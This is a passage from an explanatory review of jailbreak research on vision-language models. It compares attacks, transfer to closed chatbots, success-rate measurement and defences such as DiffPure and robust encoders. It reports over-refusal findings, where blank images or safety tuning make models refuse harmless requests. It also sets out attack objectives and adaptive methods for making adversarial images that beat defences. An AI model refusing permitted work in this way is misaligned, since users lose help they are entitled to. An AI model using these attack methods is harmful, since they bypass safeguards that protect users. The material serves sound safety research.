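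The researchers also measured a pattern in the network's internal numbers that earlier work had linked to refusing. In the later layers, this pattern was much weaker for pictures with a replaced object than for pictures that showed the dangerous object openly. The researchers suggest that the model may check for danger before it has finished putting the meaning together, which would explain how it can process a request well enough to answer it and still not refuse. They call these findings preliminary, and the measurements don't establish that the timing causes the failure to refuse.

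### What vision training does to refusals

Zong and colleagues also tested whether a language model that refuses harmful requests becomes less safe after further training on images. They gave the same text-only requests to three language models and to the vision-language models (VLMs) built on them.

| Before → after vision training | Answered harmful requests (AdvBench) | Answered harmful requests (XSTest) | Answered harmless requests that sound alarming (XSTest) |
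|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.3% → 6.5% | 9.5% → 26.5% | 74.0% → 91.2% |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.4% → 2.1% | 5.5% → 10.0% | 75.2% → 85.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 0% → 19.0% | 3.0% → 16.5% | 68.4% → 88.8% |

All three models answered more of the harmful requests after vision training. They also answered more of the harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to shoot a photo, so vision training seems to have made them more willing to answer in general.

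Some of the damage came from the training data. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data as unsafe, including sexual material and insults to religions. The original language model answered 9.5% of the harmful XSTest requests, and the smaller model trained on LLaVA's full data answered 26.5%. When the researchers removed the flagged examples and trained the smaller model again, it still answered 22.5%, so most of the loss in safety remained.

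Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* after reading 1,800 replies themselves. All three of their VLMs gave harmful answers more often than the language models they were built on. For LLaVA-1.5, the rate was 6 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on plain requests and 27.5 points higher when a typed jailbreak came first. They think the models forget how to refuse while learning to use images. But their VLMs always received an image, even if it was blank, so the test can't separate the effect of the training from that of the image.

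Adding an image, even a blank one, can make a model answer harmful requests that it would usually refuse. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,110 harmful requests with harmless images that it didn't need in order to answer. It gave unsafe replies 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.9% with a blank image and 1.9% with no image. The weights were the same each time, so the model could still refuse these requests, but it did so much less often when there was an image.

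Liu and colleagues found that the model's internal vectors for inputs with an image lay in a different region from those for text alone, and suspected that safety tuning had covered only the text region. To test this, they estimated the shift and undid it while the model was running:

$$
h^{*} = h_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})
$$

The vector *h*_image comes from the request with its real picture, *h*_text from the request alone, and *h*_blank from the request with a meaningless picture. The difference in brackets estimates the effect of having a picture at all, and α sets how much of that effect to remove. This correction cut the rate of unsafe replies from 61.5% to 3.2% without retraining, while scores on two tests of usefulness fell by about two points. The drop in unsafe replies is stronger evidence than the separate regions alone, because changing the vectors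 also changed the behaviour.

Forgotten refusals can't explain why the altered panda picture made chatbots toxic, though. Qi and colleagues point out that the developers of MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP left Vicuna's weights unchanged when they added vision. Without an image, both models are identical to Vicuna. The altered pictures still made them much more toxic than an ordinary picture did, so the search for a harmful image works even when vision training hasn't changed the language model.

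Newer models often make the opposite mistake, treating harmless requests as harmful. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank white image to 100 requests about deception or harassment that sounded harmful but weren't.

| Model | Refusals without an image | Refusals with a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
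| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

For completely neutral requests, refusals rose by at most two points on three of the four models. The blank image also made harmful requests 5 to 18 points less likely to succeed, so it made the models somewhat safer. Oddly, the effect changed with the image's colour and size. Telling the models to ignore the image removed only a small part of the effect.

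The effect was absent on several open models and reversed on two, but it was strong on Qwen3-VL-8B. So images no longer generally make models less likely to refuse. Developers may have overcorrected by tuning on harmful pictures, but the experiment only compared replies, so it couldn't show the cause.

### Safety tuning with images

VLGuard was an early attempt to fix these problems through training. Zong and colleagues chose 2,000 training images, about half of them harmful, and had GPT-4V write the requests and model answers. Each harmful image came with a request and a refusal. Each harmless image came with two requests, one to answer and one to refuse, so the model couldn't learn to refuse whenever it saw a particular picture.

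After safety tuning on VLGuard mixed with 5,000 ordinary training examples, LLaVA-1.5 refused nearly all the harmful requests with images, and its average score on two ordinary vision tests rose slightly, from 61.4 to 62.8. But it answered only 80.8% of the harmless requests that sound alarming, down from 91.2%. When tuned on VLGuard alone, it answered just 41.6% of them, while its vision score was 61.6. The vision score barely changes when a model becomes too cautious, so it's a poor measure of how much safety tuning reduces a model's usefulness.

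The researchers also computed adversarial images on the model before and after this tuning, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. This is a cleaner test than the comparison with LLaMA-2-Chat.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Toxic outputs, ordinary image | Toxic outputs, adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| No extra tuning | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| VLGuard mixed into vision training | 19.3% | 41.5% |
| VLGuard added afterwards | 15.2% | 37.9% |

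Tuning cut toxicity by half or more on an ordinary image. Under attack, the tuned models were about as toxic as the untuned model was without an attack, though still somewhat safer than the untuned model under the same attack. Including images in the tuning data therefore stopped FigStep, which uses the same kind of image each time, but did much less against an attacker who could search again for an image that works on the tuned model.

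The improvement can be fragile even when the attacker doesn't search for pixels that defeat it. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) noticed that more than 80% of the harmless questions in VLGuard begin with the same word, while other opening words appear mostly in harmful requests. They suspected that the model had partly learned to judge a request by its first word. To test this, they reworded the test questions. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They tried each reworded harmful request three times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked.

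| Training | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, reworded | Harmless requests refused, original wording | Harmless requests refused, reworded | Accuracy on a visual question test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra tuning | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 78.5% |
| VLGuard | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% | 78.2% |
| Unlearning | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% | 77.0% |

Changing the opening word undid much of the tuning and made the model refuse nearly all the harmless requests. Rewording got harmful answers about a quarter of the time on a single attempt. Paraphrases without the telltale opening word still failed, so the extra attempts alone don't explain the result.

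The last row shows unlearning, which Chen and colleagues propose instead of teaching the model to refuse. It changes the weights so that harmful requests produce meaningless internal vectors, while other training preserves the model's ordinary abilities. Rewording requests became much less effective as an attack, and accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. The model rarely refused harmful requests. In 94% of cases it gave an irrelevant reply, which is safe but could confuse someone who had asked in good faith.

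Tuning data from 2024 can also be a bad fit for a newer model. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Rong and colleagues in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21% of harmless requests before tuning, 95% after tuning on VLGuard and 64% after tuning on another safety dataset. A model that refuses almost everything would score very well on a test of only harmful requests.

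The 2026 study's tuning covers both ordinary questions about images and requests to locate something in them. Before tuning, the model refused 45.7% of harmful questions in a domain the researchers had kept out of training, but only 4.9% of harmful requests to locate things, so even a change in the kind of answer required made it much less careful. After tuning, it refused 68.9% of those harmful location requests. It refused no more than 5.3% of harmless requests similar to the training data, and its abilities stayed within 3.5 points of the original model's. This is a much better balance than in the earlier results, although the study reports somewhat more refusals of other harmless requests.

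### Could tuning catch a pirate?

All this tuning teaches the model to recognise harm. VLGuard's categories are privacy, risky behaviour, deception and discrimination, and none of them covers a model that describes a photograph in the voice of a pirate. Tuning can extend to harms missing from its examples. When Zong and colleagues left out the privacy examples, their model still refused harmful images in that category. But pirate talk, unlike a privacy violation, has nothing in common with the harms in the remaining examples.

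Training a chatbot to refuse to talk like a pirate wouldn't help, because it would then refuse users who ask for that as a harmless game. Refusing would also be the wrong response to an altered picture, since the developer wants the model to answer as though it had received the original. Training it to do that would mean showing it altered pictures paired with ordinary answers, and an attacker could still search for alterations that the training had missed.

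A slanted answer is harder to classify. VLGuard includes 55 training examples of disinformation and 109 on politics. Tuning on such examples might catch an image that made a chatbot invent a medical claim or write propaganda. It would be much less likely to catch an optimistic reading of a chart showing a falling share price, which could be an honest opinion. To detect the slant, the developer would have to compare the answer with what the chatbot would have written about the unaltered chart, and the user normally has only the altered one.

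## Do these images work on the chatbots people use now?

If a chatbot uses an open model such as Qwen3-VL, an attacker can download the model's weights and compute an image directly on it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so an attacker normally has to compute the image on a different model and hope it also works on the chatbot's model. The rates behind the JaiLIP headlines don't measure how often that happens, because Mia and Amini computed their images on the same research models they attacked.

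### Why an image may fail on a second model

The toy model of the panda attack also shows what transfer requires. There, the attacker changed every pixel value in the direction that raised the score for an abusive word, which added 9.4 in total. Now suppose a second model has weights of the same size, but some have the opposite sign. Let *q* be the share of pixel values whose weights have the same sign in both models. On the second model, the changes to those pixels raise the score and all the other changes lower it:

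$$
\Delta s = 9.4 \times \big(q - (1 - q)\big) = 9.4\,(2q - 1)
$$

If the second model also starts from a score of −7, the same image has these effects:

| Share of matching signs (*q*) | Change in score | Probability of the abusive word |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +9.4 | 92% |
| 90% | +7.6 | 64% |
| 75% | +4.7 | 9% |
| 60% | +1.9 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.1% |

The image loses most of its effect even when the two models agree on three-quarters of the pixels, so attackers sometimes compute one image on several models at once. Such an image has to rely on pixels those models agree on, and a similar model may agree on them too. Real networks aren't this simple, and there is no easy way to work out how well two chatbots agree, so researchers have to test the images on them.

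### First signs of transfer

Qi and colleagues computed images that make one model produce toxic text, then tried them on other models. An image computed on MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 17.9%, about a fifth of the rise caused by an image computed on LLaVA itself.

An image computed on MiniGPT-4 worked almost as well against InstructBLIP as one computed on InstructBLIP itself. The two models share a language model and use the same kind of image encoder, while this version of LLaVA has a different language model.

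These figures make the attack look somewhat more effective than it is. For each pair of models, the researchers tried four kinds of image, three with different limits on pixel changes and one with no limit, and reported only the strongest result. An attacker who couldn't test the images on the target model wouldn't know which kind to use. It was also fairly easy for the attack to succeed, because the prompts already invited toxic text.

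### A large search that mostly failed

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, set a harder test. They wanted images that would make a model give harmful answers that were also useful to the person asking. They worked with more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 that they built for the study, with various image encoders, language models and training data. Their objective covers both single models and groups:

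$$
\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{m \in S} \log p_m(r_n \mid q_n,\, x)
$$

Here *x* is the image, *q*ₙ is a harmful request and *r*ₙ is a useful answer to it. *S* is the set of models under attack, and *p*ₘ is the probability that model *m* gives that answer. Adding up the losses over several models favours an image that works on all of them.

Researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image worked on the model it was made to attack, whether or not the language model had gone through safety tuning. None worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model.

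The researchers then computed images to attack three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Surprisingly, attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. For any given set of models, there seem to be many images that work, and little reason to expect the one the search finds to work on another model.

The researchers tried models that were more and more alike to find out when transfer does happen. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, scored the replies for how harmful and helpful they were. The percentages below are those scores, not success rates.

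| Relation between the attacked model and the target | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, target trained on additional data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, against about 87.5% on the attacked model |
| Same model, target trained for three times as long | Score of about 40%, against about 30% without an attack |
| Same starting weights, target trained in two stages instead of one | No transfer |
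| Eight close relatives of the target attacked together | Score near the maximum, except on the model trained in two stages |

The third row involves two-stage training, in which developers first train the part that connects the image encoder to the language model, then train that part and the language model together. The finished models have the same design and started from the same weights, yet an image computed on one did not work on the other. The image apparently exploits something the particular model learned rather than its general design.

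The second row may matter most for chatbots in use. If a company keeps training its model, an image that worked last month may stop working even if nobody noticed the attack. But a closed chatbot that a company derived from one of its own open models could be more exposed than most, because attackers could compute images on the open model, which is similar.

Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to make transfer attacks despite serious efforts, but they don't claim that such attacks are impossible. They also point out that Qi and colleagues' images made other models more toxic but were not shown to jailbreak them fully. The two results are compatible, because an image can push a second model slightly towards foul language without getting it to answer a request it would normally refuse.

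### A slant that didn't reach GPT-4o

For meta-instructions, Zhang and colleagues computed images on a version of MiniGPT-4 and tried them on five other models, including GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. They designed each image to make answers positive, negative or neutral. The table shows how often answers had the intended tone, first with a clean image and then with one of the computed images.

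| Model | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 with a smaller Vicuna | 15% → 32% | 12% → 43% | 73% → 86% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | 26% → 44% | 5% → 35% | 69% → 86% |
| LLaVA | 13% → 47% | 3% → 12% | 84% → 59% |
| InstructBLIP | 11% → 31% | 26% → 42% | 63% → 88% |
| GPT-4o | 28% → 23% | 5% → 6% | 67% → 83% |

The images usually worked on the four open models. On GPT-4o, the positive image made answers slightly less positive, and the negative image had almost no effect.

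The rise in neutral answers on GPT-4o, from 67% to 83%, could mean that the attack worked or that GPT-4o describes any grainy picture more neutrally. The second possibility would also explain why the positive image lowered the share of positive answers. Testing GPT-4o with random noise of the same strength would help distinguish between these explanations, but the table makes the comparison with clean images.

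The researchers saved ten versions of each image during the computation and reported the one that worked best, which again favours the attack. This selection probably helps explain an odd result on InstructBLIP, where the transferred image produced negative answers 42% of the time, while an image computed on InstructBLIP itself did so only 18% of the time. Even with this advantage, the attack didn't make GPT-4o more positive or noticeably more negative.

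This is good evidence that an image made on MiniGPT-4 doesn't control GPT-4o's tone, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4o was safe. The researchers computed each image on a single 2023 model and didn't adapt the objective to make it transfer. They also tested transfer only for tone, not for political slants, spam or links. They suggest that GPT-4o may preprocess images in some unknown way, or that its image encoder may be too different for the attack to transfer. A better attack might have overcome either obstacle.

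### Better results on newer models

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*. They report average success rates of 84% to 98% on three recent open models, but those are white-box results. The rates for transferred images and for closed chatbots are lower:

| Target | How the attacker made the image | Typed request alone | Older attack | Jailbreak Connectivity |
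|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | With the target's weights | 5.9% | 23.0% (method from 2023) | 84.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | With the target's weights | 5.0% | 26.2% (method from 2023) | 85.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | With the target's weights | 5.2% | 24.9% (method from 2023) | 98.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | On Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.0% | 66.1% (*FORCE*) | 70.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | On Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 74.6% (*FORCE*) | 78.6% |
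| GPT-5.6 | On Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 17.3% (*FigStep*) | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 19.7% (*FigStep*) | 47.1% |

The method starts with two different images that both make a model answer the same harmful question. Blending the two doesn't always work. Of 21 evenly spaced blends, only 12 jailbroke Qwen3-VL. The researchers then replaced the straight line of blends with a curve and adjusted it until all 21 images along it worked. They conclude that successful images form connected regions rather than isolated points. An attacker can then search a whole region for images that also work elsewhere:

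$$
\min_{c} \; \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{base}(\phi_c(u)) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{transfer}(\phi_c(u))\big]
$$

*φ*_c(*u*) is the image at position *u* along a curve whose shape depends on *c*. The first loss is low when the image jailbreaks the open model whose weights the attacker has. The second loss is low when the image looks likely to work on the other targets. α sets the balance between the two losses.

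To estimate the second loss, the researchers trained two small classifiers for each extra target, using the target's actual responses to jailbreak images. One predicts whether the target would answer at all, and the other predicts whether its answer would be harmful. This is transfer in a looser sense than in the earlier experiments, because the attacker has already learned how the target behaves. Without the first classifier, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 39% on InternVL3.5 and from 79% to 56% on Gemma-3.

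But the classifiers can't fully explain why these images transferred so much better than those of Schaeffer and colleagues. The rival method, *FORCE*, doesn't use classifiers, and it still succeeded 66% and 75% of the time in this test. Newer models may be more alike, or the choice of requests and judge may have made success easier, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

Each image in the table was also made for one particular question, while Schaeffer and colleagues wanted images that would work with any question. An image for one question suits a user who wants a forbidden answer, but it would be of little use to someone who plants a picture without knowing what the victim will ask.

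Zhang, Hu and colleagues also computed universal images. On 40 new harmful requests, these succeeded 34 times on Qwen3-VL, compared with 17 for the 2023 method. The same images succeeded 22 times on average on InternVL3.5. That is much more often than the 2024 study would suggest, but both models are open.

The results on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matter most to people who use commercial chatbots. Both models were recent, though OpenAI already had GPT-6, which the researchers used as the judge. The main weakness is that the comparison has no baseline for typed requests, so the 42% on GPT-5.6 may include requests that it would also have answered if they had been typed.

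Many chatbots freely answer some of the requests, such as questions about law, money and health, but these requests alone don't explain the images' success. On GPT-5.6, the success rate was about the same for the five categories covering advice and politics (41%) as for the other eight, which include fraud, malware and physical harm (43%). The difference was larger on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 53% for the first group and 44% for the second. The images also did far better than *FigStep* on the same requests.

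### The panda method on closed models

By contrast, computed images rarely worked in a second study, *Dressed in Authority* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried the 2023 panda method on four closed models, allowing each pixel to change by up to 64/255. The method succeeded on 1.2% of harmful requests to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, 1.8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.0% to Qwen-VL-Max.

Another test, on a different set of requests, compared the panda method with typed text alone. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 45% of the time to the typed requests and 41% of the time with the computed image, averaged over 13 categories, so the image evidently did not make harmful answers more likely.

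An image like the original panda therefore seems nearly useless against these closed models. The method in *Jailbreak Connectivity* may be much more dangerous because it tailors each image to a question and searches for images that work on more than one model. But the two studies used different targets, requests and judges, so we can't attribute the gap between 1% and 42% to the method alone.

Both studies also count answers to harmful requests, which are only part of the concern raised by the pirate and panda images. The closest result for toxicity is in the hate speech category of *Jailbreak Connectivity*, where the attack succeeded on 27% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 32% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user asked for hate speech in those cases, so the figures don't measure how often an image could make a chatbot abusive in an innocent conversation.

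For personas and slants, the test of tone on GPT-4o comes closer to the chatbots people use now, but it used an early attack on a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Lan and colleagues got much stronger effects on opinions and personality by computing images on the open models they wanted to steer. The jailbreak results don't show that such effects would carry over to GPT-5.6, because getting an answer to one question is a different task from keeping up a slant over many.

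### Pictures that need no gradients

An attacker who puts the request in an image as readable words or a recognisable scene doesn't need access to the model's weights or an attack that transfers from another model, as the visual ciphers that got past Claude Haiku 4.5 showed. Success rates for these attacks on commercial models vary widely. *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks* (Croft) reports that in a public contest Gray Swan ran in spring 2025, testers using images succeeded in about 5.2% to 9.4% of attempts, depending on which of six models they attacked. Liu, Xu and colleagues succeeded on 60% to 64% of requests to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 with pictures that looked like official or scholarly documents. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 97.7% success rate on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro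 for an automated system that combines tricks in text and images.

The three rates measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that chatbots became ten times easier to attack between 2025 and 2026, or that the last attack is ten times better than the contestants' attacks.

### Why the rates don't compare

One difference is the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is:

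$$
P = 1 - (1 - p)^k
$$

If each try succeeded 7.5% of the time, the overall rate in the Gray Swan contest, at least one of ten tries would succeed 54% of the time. Zhao and colleagues allowed up to ten tries per request and counted one success as enough. The repeated tries don't explain all of their 97.7% success rate, because the attack needed only 1.9 queries on average against GPT-5, but a user who gave up after one try would have succeeded less often.

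The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan's 7.5% is 14,448 successes out of 193,309 turns of conversation. The contestants formally submitted only 41,233 attempts to the judges, and dividing the same successes by that number gives a rate of 35%. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the risk.

The choice of requests can matter even more. Liu, Xu and colleagues and *Jailbreak Connectivity* both used requests from MM-SafetyBench, which has 13 categories. In five of them (political lobbying, legal opinions, financial advice, health advice and government decisions), Liu, Xu and colleagues counted GPT-4.1's answer to every typed request as harmful. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, typed requests in those categories succeeded only 1% to 10% of the time on the three open models. Small open models are unlikely to be that much more careful than GPT-4.1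 about ordinary advice, so the two studies probably used different standards for what makes such an answer harmful.

Even results for the same attack on the same model can differ widely. Zhao and colleagues and *Jailbreak Connectivity* both tested InternVL3.5-8B with an older attack that pairs a generated picture with readable words. It succeeded 3.7% of the time in the first study and 27.8% in the second. The basic requests succeeded more often in the first study (16.0%) than in the second (5.0%), so the second study wasn't simply more lenient. This means no single factor can convert one study's rates into the other's.

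The judges are part of the problem, though not always the main part. Liu, Xu and colleagues had human experts and two models judge the same 100 replies. The humans counted 69 successes, GPT-4o 65 and Qwen-VL-Max 64, so judges can agree quite well when they apply the same standard to the same replies. But some studies count any unsafe reply as a success, while others count only replies that actually help with the request.

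A high success rate may also have little to do with the image. Zhao and colleagues tested the image and text halves of their attack separately on GPT-5, using requests about illegal activities, and found that the text accounted for most of its success. The basic request succeeded 8% of the time, the image tricks alone 24%, the text tricks alone 94%, and both together 100%.

Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because the attacks face the same requests and the same judge. On the four closed models in *Dressed in Authority*, an older attack with readable pictures succeeded 16% to 32% of the time, far more often than the computed images. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, the computed images succeeded more often than a readable attack, by 25 points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testing the old and new computed attacks on the same closed model, along with the same requests in plain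 text, would show how much of that reversal is due to better images.

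## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

OpenAI's processing of pictures may be one reason the images that Zhang and colleagues computed failed on GPT-4o. A company can also defend its chatbot deliberately by cleaning the picture, using an image encoder that small pixel changes affect less, checking the picture and question together, or checking the answer before the user reads it. It can combine these measures with safety tuning that includes images.

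Filters mostly protect chatbots that a company hosts. As Qi and colleagues point out, someone who downloads an open model and wants forbidden text from it can leave the filters out.

### Cleaning the image

DiffPure cleans pictures with a diffusion model, a network that developers train to produce realistic images by removing noise step by step. The defence starts by adding random noise to the incoming image:

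$$
x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\; \eta
$$

Here *x*₀ is the incoming image, η is random noise, and √(1 − α_t) is the noise level. At a level of 0.5, the mixture contains 0.87 times the image and 0.5 times the noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in the lost detail with realistic photographic detail. The panda's outline survives, but the restored fur is unlikely to contain the attacker's faint pattern.

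The restoration is essential. In the toy model of the panda attack, random noise barely changed the score, so adding noise alone to an altered picture would leave the attack almost intact.

Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which cleans images, on their altered panda images with MiniGPT-4. The table shows the share of outputs that Perspective rated toxic. With an unaltered panda image and no cleaning, the share was 34.8%.

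| Limit on pixel changes | No cleaning | Noise level 0.25 | Noise level 0.5 | Noise level 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| None | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Cleaning images with DiffPure cut the highest rate of toxic outputs from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3%, which is about normal for this model. The subtlest attack, with changes of up to 16/255, was the hardest to remove, and cleaning still left 37.5% to 49.8% of outputs toxic. Qi and colleagues conclude that all three noise levels work, but at the lowest level DiffPure removed only 3.8 of the 18.8 percentage points that this attack had added.

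In that same case, the toxic output left after cleaning was mostly profanity. Cleaning cut identity attacks from 8.4% to 4.0%, not far from the normal 2.7%, but profanity stayed at about 37%. The cleaned image may itself make the model swear more, regardless of how much of the attack remains. Running an ordinary panda image through DiffPure would test this, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

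Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of cleaning pictures that carried meta-instructions: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to shrink the file; adding random noise without then restoring the picture; and DiffPure. The table shows how often MiniGPT-4's answers had the tone the attacker wanted.

| Image and defence | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 18% | 16% | 66% |
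| Altered, no defence | 44% | 33% | 70% |
| Altered, JPEG | 23% | 10% | 63% |
| Altered, noise only | 66% | 32% | 64% |
| Altered, DiffPure | 23% | 11% | 72% |

JPEG compression and DiffPure brought positive and negative answers back to roughly their normal rates. In Zhang and colleagues' own figures, negative answers hardly changed with noise and positive ones became more common. This contradicts their statement that noise worked about as well as the other two defences.

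JPEG compression takes almost no computation. DiffPure runs a second large network on every picture, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it works properly only on pictures similar to those its diffusion model was trained on. It may need retraining for other kinds. In charts and screenshots, for example, the diffusion model might change one digit into another, and toxicity and tone scores wouldn't reveal such errors.

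### When the attacker knows about the defence

The attackers in both tables computed their images as if there were no cleaning. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and computes an image to survive it:

$$
x_{adv} = \underset{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{B}}{\arg\min} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[-\log p(y \mid t(\hat{x}))\big]
$$

This is the panda objective with one addition, *t*, which stands for one run of the cleaning step. The attacker averages the loss over many runs to find an image that makes the wanted text *y* likely whatever noise the defence adds. A defence tested only against attackers unaware of it may fail once an attacker takes it into account.

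Qi and colleagues didn't test DiffPure against an adaptive attack, and they warn that a well-designed one might weaken it. Zhang and colleagues ran a preliminary adaptive test, replacing the faint changes across the whole picture with a visible patch, a technique from Bailey and colleagues. Against JPEG compression, the patch produced positive answers 52% of the time, compared with 23% for the original attack. Against DiffPure, the patch produced them 25% of the time. Zhang and colleagues leave the design of a subtle adaptive attack to future work.

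*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports that strong random transformations of the image were surprisingly effective. They raised scores on altered images from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained encoders, with little loss on ordinary images. The attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations, so the test wasn't adaptive.

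### A more robust image encoder

A company can also use adversarial training to change how the model reads pictures. At each training step, the developer computes the altered picture that disturbs the network most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the disturbance.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this to CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA and many other VLMs. Their loss for an image *x* is:

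$$
\mathcal{L}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|\phi(z) - \phi_{Org}(x)\|_2^2
$$

φ is the new encoder, φ_Org is the original one, and *z* is any version of the image within the budget ε. The loss is the largest squared distance between the new encoder's vectors for an altered image and the original encoder's vectors for the unaltered one. If training makes it small, the altered panda looks to the language model much like the ordinary panda always did. The new encoder can therefore replace the old one without any retraining of the rest of the chatbot.

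Qi and colleagues had dismissed adversarial training as requiring far too much computation for models of this size. But adversarially training only the encoder took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained one encoder against image changes of up to 2/255 and another against changes of up to 4/255. They attacked each complete system using its own weights, so the attacks were adaptive. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where "altered" means changed by up to 4/255.

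| Test | Original encoder | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about ordinary images | 74.5% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Correct answers about altered images | 0% | 23.0% | 30.5% |
| Correct answers about text in ordinary images | 37.1% | 31.9% | 27.6% |
| Correct answers about text in altered images | 0% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Attacker's exact sentence appears | 100% | 2.0% | 0% |

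The attacker could no longer make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, but could still make it answer most questions wrongly. Schlarmann and colleagues write that hidden attacks on users are "no longer possible" with their encoder. That overstates the result, which covered only six target sentences on 25 images each, with small pixel changes. They did run an unusually long search for each attack, after finding that a shorter one succeeded much less often and would have made the defence look better than it was.

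Another of their tests shows that evaluating a defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it can be misleading. It scored how closely LLaVA's captions matched ones written by people, on a scale that can exceed 100. With the encoder trained at 2/255, LLaVA scored 109.9 on ordinary images. Altered images computed on the original LLaVA did not lower the defended model's score, which was 115.5. When the attacker computed the images on the defended model instead, the score fell to 31.0.

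The more robust encoder cut LLaVA's accuracy on text in images by a quarter, a serious drawback for a chatbot that people use to read documents. It also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture. When the encoder was used on its own to sort satellite photographs into categories, its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%.

The encoder helped against the 2023 panda method too, which Schlarmann and colleagues ran afresh on each version of LLaVA with 40 harmful requests.

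| Limit on pixel changes | Harmful answers, original encoder | Harmful answers, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| 32/255 | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The protection held against changes much larger than those used in training, but it weakened at 64/255, where LLaVA answered 9 of the 11 requests for identity attacks. Someone using the image as a jailbreak can make the changes as large as needed. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and say it might overestimate robustness, since better attacks may follow.

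Later studies have tried to improve this trade-off. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reintroduces text into CLIP's adversarial training. An earlier method used only fixed category names, which made the encoder fit those categories too closely, and Schlarmann and colleagues used no text. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports that LLaVA resisted jailbreaks when trained with an encoder that had undergone adversarial training on a much larger scale.

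Malik and colleagues argue that keeping the new encoder's vectors close to CLIP's limits how robust it can become. They dropped that requirement and trained LLaVA to work with the new encoder. Under strong attacks, this raised caption scores by 28 points on average and accuracy on visual questions by 11.7 percentage points, compared with encoders swapped in without such training. Adversarial training of the whole model then added 1.9 points to caption scores and 4.3 percentage points to accuracy. The same training made an ordinary LLaVA worse on both ordinary and altered images, so the model needs a robust encoder first.

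They also report much less toxic text under jailbreak attacks of every strength they tried, although they hadn't trained the model against jailbreaks. The attackers in these encoder and jailbreak tests had the defended model's weights. However, the improvements are for altered images, and to get them a company would have to retrain much of its chatbot rather than replace one part. The experiments also used an old model, LLaVA-1.5.

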